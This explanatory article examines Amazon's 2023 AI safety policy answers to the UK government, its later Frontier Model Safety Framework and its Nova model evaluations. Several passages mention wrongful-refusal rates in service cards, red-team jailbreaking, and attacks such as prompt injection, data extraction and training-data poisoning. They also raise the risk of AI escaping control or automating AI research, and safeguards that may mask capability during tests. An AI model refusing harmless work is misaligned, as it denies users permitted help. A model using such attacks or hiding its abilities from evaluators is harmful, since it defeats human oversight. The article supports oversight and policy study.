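# Amazon's AI safety policies for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

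## What did the UK government ask AI companies to publish in 2023?

Amazon's *AI Safety Summit – Enhancing Frontier AI Safety* (2023) is a set of written answers to questions from the UK government about how the company tests, secures and monitors its AI models. The government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Amazon's answers mainly concern Titan, its family of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses.

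### The request and its timetable

Formal preparations began on 4 September 2023, when the government opened talks with other countries and some AI developers. It also published five objectives for the summit, which a minister repeated to Parliament on 19 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). One objective concerned the measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, and the request to the companies served that objective.

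Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the request in September. The companies published their policies on 27 October, and the summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, took part in a session there on safety testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

Official sources give two different counts of the companies. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A news agency report from the same morning, LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), named the same six. The web page where the government collected the policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023), also lists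 a seventh, the American AI start-up Inflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a footnote to MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that Inflection was "a late addition to the list". By 9 November the government was naming all seven, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

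### The nine areas

The government asked each company to describe its policies in nine areas. A copy of the UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023) shows that the summit's website linked every company's answers under the same nine headings, so a reader could go straight from Amazon's answer on security to Meta's.

The UK government took six of its nine areas from eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies, including Amazon, had made at the White House in July 2023. It added the other three areas itself.

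| Area | In plain words | White House commitment it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Set out in advance which risks or capabilities would trigger safeguards, or a pause, as models grow stronger | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test what a model can do, partly by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm | Internal and external red teaming |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, users and other developers what a model can do and where it is risky | Information sharing; public reports on capabilities and limits |
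| Security controls including securing model weights | Protect the model from theft, above all its weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run it | Safeguards for unreleased weights |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a way to report flaws | Incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Help people to tell when AI has made or altered something | Watermarks or records of origin for sound and images |
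| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Study the dangers and look for remedies | Research on societal risks |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Make harmful use difficult, and notice it when it happens | None |
| Data input controls and audits | Check training data and remove what could make a model more dangerous | None |

Nothing on the UK list corresponds to the eighth White House commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

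The two governments also differed over which models to cover. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful overall than any then released. Amazon could therefore sign in July without promising anything specific about its existing Titan models. At least on capability scaling, the UK asked about "current models" as well as future ones.

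Soares thought most of the requests were reasonable but incomplete. His main complaint was that MIRI found no call for independent risk assessment. He wanted a panel of outside actuaries to do this, so that the public would not have to rely on a company's own account of its caution. He also objected to the premise of capability scaling. He thought the government had accepted that developers would keep building stronger models until some warning sign appeared, when they should hold back unless they could show a need to continue. His first complaint is reasonable even if one doesn't share his view of the danger, because the companies described themselves and the request included no means of checking what they wrote.

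### The government practice paper

On the day the companies published their policies, the UK Government issued a companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It lists practices a developer might follow in each of the nine areas, in far more detail than the one-sentence descriptions on the page of company policies. For capability scaling, for example, it lists seven practices.

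The paper's first practice is to assess a model's risks, such as helping criminals attack computer systems, before training as well as before release, because someone might steal or leak a model that the company never meant to sell. The company then sets a risk threshold, a level of added danger it will not accept. It should define the threshold by specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed it. The government advised setting thresholds conservatively, with lower buffer levels that prompt action early. It also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk.

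Next, the company commits to specific protections at each threshold and assesses the risk that remains with them in place. It matches the protections to the stage the model has reached, since a public release of the weights is harder to reverse than a small internal trial. If the model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready, the company should be prepared to pause training or reduce customers' access, and it may need to warn customers beforehand that this could happen. Finally, for oversight, the company shares details of its risk assessments and protections with governments and other AI companies, and it makes people inside the company accountable for the policy, for example through board sign-off, with some form of outside verification.

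None of this was compulsory. The UK Government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and described the paper as a potential menu for the very few organisations at the cutting edge. It said developers were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, but it also offered the paper as a guide to what good policy might look like. *AI Safety Policies*, an outside review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, treated it as such a guide, counting 42 practices and scoring six of the companies against them.

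It is less clear whether the companies had seen those practices when they wrote their answers. The dates do not fit well with the ministerial statement of 9 November, which says the companies published their policies in response to the practice paper. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) notes that the company had sent the government its answers in a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the paper came out. Amazon's document has no such date, but its headings differ from the paper's in order and wording (for example, "Monitoring for Patterns of Misuse"), which suggests that Amazon worked from an earlier questionnaire. However, the government consulted companies while drafting the paper, so some may have known parts of it in advance.

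### Amazon's position in October 2023

Amazon sold access to its own and other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that lets customers build software on foundation models without running the models themselves. Bedrock opened to all customers on 28 September 2023, the month of Donelan's request, with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI and Amazon, according to a notice from AWS (2023). Anthropic and Meta were therefore answering the government's questions about models that Amazon also offered.

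Titan, Amazon's own model family within Bedrock, had two branches at the time. Titan Text writes and summarises text and answers questions, while Titan Embeddings turns text into numbers that software can search and compare. Titan Embeddings was already on general sale, according to Amazon's *AWS Announces Powerful New Offerings to Accelerate Generative AI Innovation*, but Amazon told the government that Titan Text was in limited preview for selected customers. Two versions of Titan Text, Express and Lite, went on general sale only on 29 November, almost four weeks after the summit (AWS, 2023). Most of the government's questions applied to Titan Text, which few people outside Amazon could yet use.

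Titan Text meets the first half of the government's definition of frontier AI because it is a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether it meets the second half, which requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones.

The best evidence that Titan was a frontier model is the scope line of the White House commitments, which names it beside OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 in describing the industry frontier of July 2023. This evidence is limited because the line gives them as examples of released models that a future model would have to surpass, without ranking them or citing any test. The UK government treated Amazon as a frontier company by sending it the request. However, the law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, in summarising the definition of frontier AI, gave ChatGPT, Claude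 and Bard as examples and no Amazon model.

Amazon's own figures make it unlikely that the Titan models it had in October 2023 matched the best models of the time. In May 2024 Amazon released a newer model, Titan Text Premier, and reported that it scored 70.4% on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects (Amazon, 2024). In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored 71.8%. The newer Titan model was therefore only about level with GPT-3.5, whose successor, GPT-4, was already on the White House list ten months earlier. This is only one benchmark, and Amazon chose rivals of similar price.

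Press reports from the week after the summit also suggest that Amazon's existing models were behind the leading ones. *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* (Hu, 2023) cites two people familiar with the project, who said Amazon was training a much larger model, code-named Olympus, which it hoped would rival the top models of OpenAI and Google's parent company. An extract from the same report on the news site OODA Loop refers to Titan as one of the "smaller models" that Amazon had already trained. Gardizy wrote in *Amazon’s ‘Olympus’ Model Faces Steep Odds* that Titan had got off to a rough start and that Amazon hoped Olympus would help it catch up. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a commentary on the company policies, states outright that Amazon was not developing frontier models, and offers this as the charitable explanation for how general its answers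 were.

Titan probably fell short of the definition of frontier AI, though the government never published a test to settle this. This affects how much one could fairly expect of Amazon, because the UK Government had written that some practices, including capability scaling, were "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". Amazon could have replied that the question about capability scaling did not apply to Titan. It did not, and it never stated in the document whether it regarded Titan as a frontier model. That reply would not have covered all of Amazon's work, since the company was also hosting Anthropic's Claude and, if the press reports are right, training a model meant to compete at the frontier.

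### The form of the document

Amazon began its response by saying it had worked on machine learning for more than 25 years, in shopping recommendations, warehouse robots, delivery drones and the Alexa voice assistant. It then described AWS products, including Bedrock, Titan and the programming assistant CodeWhisperer. It called itself both a developer of AI technology and a deployer of AI tools and services.

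After the introduction, Amazon's document has nine sections, one for each area. In each, Amazon reprinted the government's question in full and answered it directly underneath. The questions are more demanding than the area titles suggest. In the first, on capability scaling, the government asked for any policy document, draft or final, that governs decisions about increasingly capable models, including "the conditions under which you’d consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment". In others, it asked how quickly the company responds to flaws reported by outsiders, how the company measures whether its monitoring for misuse works, and how it makes sure the information it shares is accurate.

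## How did Amazon say it would judge whether a model was safe to release?

Amazon did not say what would make a model too dangerous to release, or under what conditions it would stop developing a model or disclose a risk, for example to governments. The UK government had asked about all three, but Amazon answered in fewer than 200 words and attached no policy document.

Amazon came closest to stating a release condition in its answer on security, where it wrote that staff must deal with all significant security risks before a service can launch. That rule is mainly about attacks on the service, so it would not obviously stop Amazon from releasing a well-defended model that gave users dangerous help.

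On capability scaling, Amazon said it assesses a model by looking at how customers will use it, working out who might misuse it and how (threat modelling), and running red teaming. It then judges the model's overall risk relative to a baseline, such as the harm a malicious person could do with the internet alone. Amazon concluded that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond that baseline.

### The baseline comparison

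For example, suppose Amazon wants to know whether a model helps people break into out-of-date web servers. It recruits 200 volunteers of similar skill and randomly splits them into two groups of 100. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use the model. Ten people succeed in the first group and 11 in the second. The model's effect is the difference, one extra success per hundred people, which could easily be chance. Amazon would conclude that the model adds no measurable risk, even though 11 people broke in while using it, because about as many would have succeeded without it. Amazon's definition covers the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, so the evaluators would also check whether people with the model did more damage.

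Now suppose that 30 people succeed with a later model. It adds 20 successes per hundred, but Amazon can't tell from the comparison alone whether 20 is too many. If Amazon had decided beforehand not to release a model that adds more than five successes per hundred without extra protections, it would know that this model needed them. A company can use both a baseline comparison to measure risk and a threshold to decide how to act on the result, but in 2023 Amazon described only the comparison.

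There is a good case for measuring risk this way, because the comparison isolates the difference that a release would make. A rule based only on what a model can do might block it for repeating information found in any library. The comparison also lets a company respond to new evidence instead of keeping a limit it set when the tests were poor.

The main argument for adding a threshold is about incentives, because the company decides how much risk it will tolerate before it has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it. Its engineers also learn early which protections they will need, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. The government's seven scaling practices rely on thresholds like this. A badly chosen threshold can do harm, but a company can change it openly and explain why. Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell when the company has become more tolerant of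 risk.

The baseline can also rise. Once the model with 30 successes is freely available online, the internet-only group in the example will score about 30 too. A newer model that raises the score to 35 then adds only five, although the success rate has more than tripled since the first test. Some developers guard against this by keeping the baseline fixed. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and for weapons risks Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Amazon gave no date for its baseline.

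Amazon's conclusion about Titan is plausible, since Titan was probably less capable than frontier models. But Amazon published no results to support the conclusion, so readers could not verify it.

### The three unsolved questions

After its conclusion about Titan, Amazon discussed future models and named three scientific problems that hindered objective measurement. It didn't explicitly say that these problems were why it had no threshold, but it gave no other reason in its answer.

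In 2023, companies lacked a shared framework for defining and measuring a "capability", which made it hard to hold them all to the same threshold. Each company could still set its own. METR dates the first policy built on such thresholds to September 2023, a month before Amazon's answers came out.

Amazon also wanted a better understanding of how capabilities relate to risk, because a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. That is a fair objection to a threshold based on general test scores. But the government had asked when Amazon would consider deployment unsafe, and Amazon could have answered in terms of added risk, which it said it was already assessing.

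The remaining problem was how to provably enforce limits on a model's behaviour. This seems to be an argument for a threshold, since a company that can't prove that its safeguards will hold has a reason to stop earlier.

The three problems justify setting only a provisional threshold, but not going without one. Amazon set thresholds in 2025 without having solved these problems.

### Testing and red teaming

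The government also asked how Amazon assesses the full range of its models' capabilities and their potential for harm in real conditions, including misuse. Amazon answered more fully here. For Titan Text, it listed ten areas of possible failure: overall usefulness, controllability, privacy, security, fairness, safety, robustness, explainability, veracity and alignment. It tests single components, subsystems and the whole system during development, before release and afterward. It ties each test to a risk and classifies tests by who runs them, whether people or software supply the inputs and judge the results, and their statistical power.

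Amazon's methods include public and in-house benchmarks, datasets modelled on customers' likely uses, and automated red teaming. Independent parties also try to "jailbreak" the model by hand, which means getting it to break its own rules. Amazon said it tracks changes in both the dataset and the model because test results depend on both.

Amazon wrote that it brings in experts from outside the development team when a risk requires specialist knowledge. These experts may still work for Amazon, since its examples include its own security experts as well as hired red-teaming firms. Amazon did not name the firms, report what they found or say whether a bad result could delay a release.

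Amazon did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons anywhere in the document. It also did not mention criminals using a model to carry out cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping human control. "Safety" and "alignment" might cover all of these, but Amazon defined neither word, so readers cannot tell whether it had tested Titan for any of them.

### AI Service Cards

The government's questions about model reporting covered information for governments, other AI developers, customers and the online platforms where AI-generated material is likely to appear. Amazon replied mainly about customers, saying it was using Titan Text's limited preview to gather their feedback and preparing an AI Service Card for the Titan models.

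An AI Service Card is a public document about one AI service. It has four parts: an overview of how the service works, its intended uses and limits, its design with some example test results, and advice on deployment. Amazon described this format in detail but did not describe a process for checking a card's accuracy, which the government had also asked about. In the same answer, it did not mention giving governments or other developers more information than it would give customers.

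AWS later published the promised card, reporting that Titan Text Express gave harmful responses in 0.14% of test cases and wrongly declined 19.65% of harmless prompts.

AWS struck a different balance with the newer Titan Text Premier. Its card for the model, *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025), reports a harmful-response rate of 0.68% and a wrongful-refusal rate of 2.1%. If the tests were comparable, AWS accepted nearly five times as many harmful responses in exchange for about a ninth as many wrongful refusals. That may well be a sensible trade for a business product. But AWS gave no pass mark with the figures, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the dataset is private.

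In the Premier card, AWS also applied the baseline comparison to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which Amazon had not mentioned in October 2023. AWS saw no indication that Titan increased access to information about these threats compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts, but it gave no figures. Including paid experts makes the test much easier to pass than a comparison with the internet alone, since a model could help an amateur a good deal and still add nothing to what a hired specialist would provide.

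AWS has kept the format for its newer models. In December 2025, it issued a card for Nova 2 Lite, part of the Nova family that followed Titan.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The UK Government's statement on the summit's safety-testing session lists AWS among ten industry participants. They and the governments present agreed that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring external evaluations take place. The UK had just launched its AI Safety Institute and planned to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. The statement doesn't commit any company to handing over a model or specify what should happen if a model does badly.

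Six months later, Amazon made a much more specific promise, which covered what it had left out of its 2023 answer. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, it was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

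### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework sets three "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crosses one unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

| Risk | Amazon's threshold, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model gives expert-level interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably make and use such a weapon |
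| Cyberattacks | The model enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of AI models that pose severe risks |

To cross Amazon's threshold for either weapons or cyberattacks, a model must provide "material uplift", meaning significant help beyond the baseline of what public research and existing tools already offer. Amazon did not quantify "material" or "reliably", so its staff still have to use a lot of judgement.

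Evaluators first look for the most a model can do, using automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which are controlled trials like the one in the invented example. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. Some are meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability, for instance by removing hazardous training data or filtering prompts and answers. Others protect the model's weights and filters from tampering. The evaluators report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make what the framework calls a "go/no-go decision".

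This largely answers the government's 2023 question about deployment, but not the one about development. In Seoul, Amazon promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not control, but in the framework it promised only not to deploy one. METR likewise counts Amazon among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. The omission matters most for automated AI research, because a model that could do this work might be dangerous inside Amazon before any customer had access to it. Amazon kept its emphasis on release in September 2026, when a spokesperson said that companies should release models when they are ready and safe but did not call for an industry slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

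The framework also applies only to models that Amazon develops. It does not set thresholds for other companies' models that Amazon sells through Bedrock, such as Anthropic's Claude.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon first described in detail how it used the framework in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). A team from Amazon's responsible AI group tested Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, against all three thresholds. Two outside organisations reviewed parts of the work, Nemesys Insights on weapons and METR on AI research. The team concluded that the model was safe for public release.

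The evidence on weapons is the least reassuring. Nova Premier scored 84% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, only two percentage points above an earlier model, Nova Pro, and 66% on a chemical one, only three points above. It improved more at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, from 34% to 48% on a multiple-choice test and from 10% to 23% on an open-ended one.

Nemesys then asked the model 120 biology questions, and three experts scored each response without knowing its source. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological weapons threshold.

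This exercise showed that Nova Premier gave accurate answers to dangerous questions. Because it had no comparison group working without the model, it could not show how much those answers added to what people could find elsewhere, which is what Amazon's threshold concerns. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cyberattacks than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 practical hacking challenges. Amazon's internal security teams also tried to get the model to write malware and find unknown software flaws, and judged that it stayed within the threshold. No outside organisation reviewed this part.

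The finding on AI research has better support. METR examined the model's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. In a separate set of 100 simulations, copies of the model worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged Nova Premier's behaviour for review in 56% of them, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. The Amazon team reviewed the flagged cases and found none that crossed a threshold.

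Content filters were running during some tests, which weakens more than one of these results. In one hacking challenge, the filters blocked the model before it could finish its attack. That is useful evidence about the filters, but the framework calls for evaluators to find the outer limit of a model's abilities. METR recommended repeating some of its checks with the safeguards off, in case they had hidden what the model could do.

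### Later evaluations and versions

Nova Premier was close to retirement by July 2026, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). By then Amazon had published a second evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), for which Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, though it placed the model below the overall weapons threshold. Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response.

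Nova 2.0 Lite also scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. A high score on such questions doesn't mean a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the model was below the threshold.

In 2023 Amazon reported that Titan added no safety risk over the baseline. Nova 2.0 Lite would have failed that test because it added some radiological risk, at least before the extra safeguards. It passed under the framework because the threshold for added risk is now much higher than zero, though Amazon's rule is also clearer and its evidence is better.

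Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. No later version appears to be public as of December 2026, though Amazon may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged. In October 2025, Amazon still linked to the original in a report to the G7's Hiroshima process, an international scheme for reporting on AI practices. The original therefore seems to have still applied when Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December.

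A California law, SB 53, now requires some developers to publish a framework of this kind, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. It applies to developers that use extraordinary amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but it is less clear whether it meets the computing test. Amazon does not appear to have published a separate framework under the law. If it is relying on its 2025 framework, it may need to add to it, because SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they govern the internal use of their frontier models, and Amazon's main commitments are about public release.

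## What did Amazon say about security, misuse, training data and research?

In its other six answers, Amazon mostly described how it already ran its cloud-computing business and said the same practices covered AI. It gave security rules that an auditor could check. It left direct questions unanswered about misuse and about flaws reported by outsiders. Nearly all the research it listed was about fairness and privacy.

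### Security

The government asked how companies protect their models, and the materials used to build them, from theft, damage and loss. Amazon answered at length but mentioned model weights only once, to say that its "logical and physical security" protected Titan's weights along with the rest of the model. Most of the practices it described would apply equally well to other sensitive data.

| Practice | What it guards against | Bearing on model weights |
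|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: people and software get only the access their work requires | A dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account | Limits who can copy the weights, depending on how strictly Amazon applies it |
| Two-person code review: no engineer can add code until another has inspected it | One person slipping in a flaw or a back door | Indirect, through the software around the model |
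| Phishing-resistant sign-in for all staff | Criminals who trick staff into giving away their login details | Makes a stolen password less useful for reaching the weights |
| Data centre access only for screened staff, or for others with a stated reason, a time limit and a specified area | Someone walking in to steal or tamper with equipment | Protects the machines that store the weights |
| Penetration testing before launch: specialists try to break into the service | Flaws that the developers missed | Could expose a route to the weights, though Amazon did not say that testers look for one |

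These practices help protect weights, since a thief would probably need a stolen account, a software flaw or an accomplice inside the company. Amazon also said it monitors for insider threats and has a team of former law enforcement personnel to investigate them. But it did not say how many people could copy Titan's weights or whether testers had ever tried to, and a reader would need both details to judge how hard the model would be to steal. Amazon had some reason to be discreet, because a full account of its defences would help attackers, but a rough headcount would hardly help them.

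The AI-specific parts of the answer mainly covered attacks on the model's inputs and training. Amazon named prompt injection (giving the model instructions that override its intended ones), data extraction (getting the model to reveal private data) and poisoning of the training data. It said it had responded with automated prompt tests, guardrails during training and use, and extra training to help the model resist malicious prompts.

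Two years later, the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the Hiroshima reporting scheme, asked companies, including Amazon, more directly how they limit access to unreleased model weights and how often they review their security. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains a two-sentence reply, one sentence of which refers readers to the company's Frontier Model Safety Framework. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a 2026 post, the security chief Amy Herzog wrote that Mantle, a newer part of Bedrock, had "industry-leading" protection for model weights, but she did not explain how that protection works.

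### Flaws reported by outsiders

The government also asked how each company encourages people to report flaws in a released model, and how fast it fixes them. Amazon said it was extending its existing channels for security reports to its AI products. It promised to investigate every report quickly, coordinate notices to customers affected by confirmed vulnerabilities, and publish bulletins on significant ones. It also intended to join programmes for sharing threat information with other companies.

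Amazon gave no response times for reports of flaws and mentioned no rewards. It also didn't say what counts as a vulnerability, which matters more for AI than for ordinary software. A conventional security flaw is usually a coding mistake that an engineer can patch, but if a prompt gets Titan to explain how to make a poison, Amazon might have to retrain the model or add a filter. Amazon wrote that the extended channels would help with "new categories of safety risk", so it probably wanted reports of such prompts, but it didn't say what it would do with them.

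By October 2025, Amazon had told the OECD that it invested in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Anthropic, not Amazon, has now published some response times. Herzog's AWS post credits Anthropic with the "first structure for issue severity and response for cyber-capable models", which covers problems that people report in Claude Fable 5, a model available on Bedrock.

### How Bedrock handles misuse

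Suppose a company has built a homework helper on Titan, through Bedrock, and a pupil asks it how to make a bomb. Amazon says its first protections were in place before the request, because it had screened the training data for material that could make the model unsafe and used human feedback to train the model away from harmful answers.

When the request arrives, a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) labels it with a type of harm and a confidence level. Bedrock blocks the request if it breaks a policy in force. Otherwise Titan writes an answer, and a classifier checks the answer before the pupil sees it.

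Amazon also looks for patterns in what the classifiers flag. If the homework helper keeps sending suspicious requests, Amazon may ask the company how it is using Bedrock, and it can suspend the company's access. It said it would consider how serious and frequent the violations were, whether the company cooperated, and whether the company had its own ways of preventing misuse. Because Amazon's customer is the company, suspension would also cut off all the other pupils. A separate Trust & Safety team investigates complaints from third parties.

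In 2023 Amazon said that Bedrock stored no prompts or outputs and classified them without human review. Other developers with models on Bedrock, such as Anthropic, could receive only aggregated and anonymised figures from the classifiers. This protected customers' secrets, but if someone found a trick that the classifiers missed, Amazon would have no stored text to search for it later.

The government had asked how companies measure whether their monitoring works, but Amazon did not answer. Its classifier figures show how often the software raised an alarm, not how often it was right. Amazon could have tested the filters on known harmful and harmless prompts and reported what share of each the filters blocked. The results AWS later published in its AI Service Cards come closest to this, but they are from prepared tests, so they can't show how much real misuse AWS detects. Amazon also gave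 no response times for misuse.

### Thirty-day retention for Claude Fable

In October 2025, Amazon was still telling the OECD that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts. This stopped being true for Anthropic's most capable models on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* began requiring that prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days for safety purposes on every platform that offers these models.

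Customers at first had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, and Anthropic also required human review. This data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, objected that Bedrock was no longer a neutral broker between customers and model makers.

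For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS now retains prompts and outputs itself for up to 30 days, and Amazon personnel can review them. AWS states that the model's developer does not receive or review this content, and it calls the older sharing arrangement "legacy".

Retention terms depend on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that for most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, and that eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. AWS's *Data retention* states that the terms did not change for models released before Fable 5. Customers can also set their accounts to zero retention, and Bedrock then rejects requests to models that require storage. Amazon's 2023 statement therefore no longer describes all of Bedrock, but customers can still avoid retention by choosing models that don't require it.

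There is a good safety argument for the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reported that some attackers had misused the company's models with login credentials stolen from business customers. Such theft is hard to spot without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour, because each request seems to come from a legitimate customer. However, strangers may read confidential material, which a bank or a hospital may be unable to accept.

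Anthropic proposes to solve this by keeping the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. It announced the plan on 1 September 2026, with support for Bedrock, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. By 23 November, business customers could store their prompts and responses themselves, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

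### AI-generated content

The government asked how companies were addressing the use of AI for propaganda and deception, including any work on watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-made material. Amazon pointed to its new AWS Responsible AI Policy. Under the policy, customers may not use AWS's AI services for intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, harassment, child abuse, or imitation of someone's voice or likeness without consent. They also may not deliberately get around safety filters, or let an AI system perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation.

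These prohibitions are clear, and Amazon could suspend a customer who broke them, but they do little to help someone trace a fake picture to its source. Amazon said only that it was "actively exploring" watermarks and tools to detect them. It wanted a watermark that would survive tampering without spoiling the content or slowing the service. This was reasonable at the time, since the Titan models in its document didn't produce sound or images.

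Amazon later followed through on watermarking. Its Titan Image Generator adds an invisible watermark to every image by default, according to a document from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. In its OECD report, Amazon listed invisible watermarks for three Nova models, Canvas, Reel and Sonic, which produce images, video and speech. It also said people can check whether content came from a Nova model. This check can't show that a picture is genuine, because another company's model may have made it.

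### Training data

Amazon trained Titan on data licensed from third parties, open-source datasets, and publicly available data "where appropriate". Before using a dataset, AWS reviewed it for bias, toxicity, legal issues and other aspects of quality. Amazon named no dataset and did not say how much came from each source, what would lead it to reject a dataset, or how it treated copyrighted work that anyone can read online.

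Amazon was more specific about testing for bias, but gave no results. It wrote artificial prompts that referred to people of different races, religions, genders and political views, and used bias metrics to compare Titan's responses.

Much of the rest of the answer covers how Amazon handles customers' data, which matters to a business deciding whether to use Bedrock but doesn't show what data Titan was trained on. A customer can train a private copy of a model on its own documents, and Amazon promised not to use those documents to train the original model. It also said that customers choose the region where AWS stores their content, and that it would try to redirect any government demand for the content to the customer.

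Amazon also did not say that it removed information useful for making weapons, though its statement about screening out unsafe data might include this. Part of the reason is that the government's question named privacy, copyright and bias as the concerns, although its heading was about data controls and audits.

Amazon later described its training data somewhat more fully. AWS now lists proprietary and synthetic (artificially generated) data among the types it may use. Amazon also disclosed that it crawls the web for data for its Nova models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. By July 2026 the company had published a summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite, which outside researchers assessed in AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026).

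### Research

The government asked about research into the "societal, safety and security risks" of AI. Amazon gave the most detail on Fairness in AI, a three-year, $20 million programme that it had funded jointly with the US National Science Foundation since 2019. The programme had supported 70 academics at more than 40 institutions and produced 283 publications. Amazon's own research awards also had a fairness track worth about $1 million, and the company offered a yearly grant for cybersecurity research, including the security of generative AI.

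Amazon listed five recent papers. Four were about bias or fairness, covering topics such as how language models treat transgender and non-binary people and how to detect bias in face recognition when identity labels are missing. The fifth was about privacy in speech recordings. None was about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

Of the programmes, the cybersecurity grant comes closest to those risks. Amazon also said its university hubs had funded more than 120 projects but did not give their subjects, so some may have been relevant. The list does answer the part of the question about societal risks, and fairness research addresses harms that people already experience, but the list is much weaker on safety. It also includes scholarships and free machine learning courses, which may be worthwhile but are not research into AI's risks.

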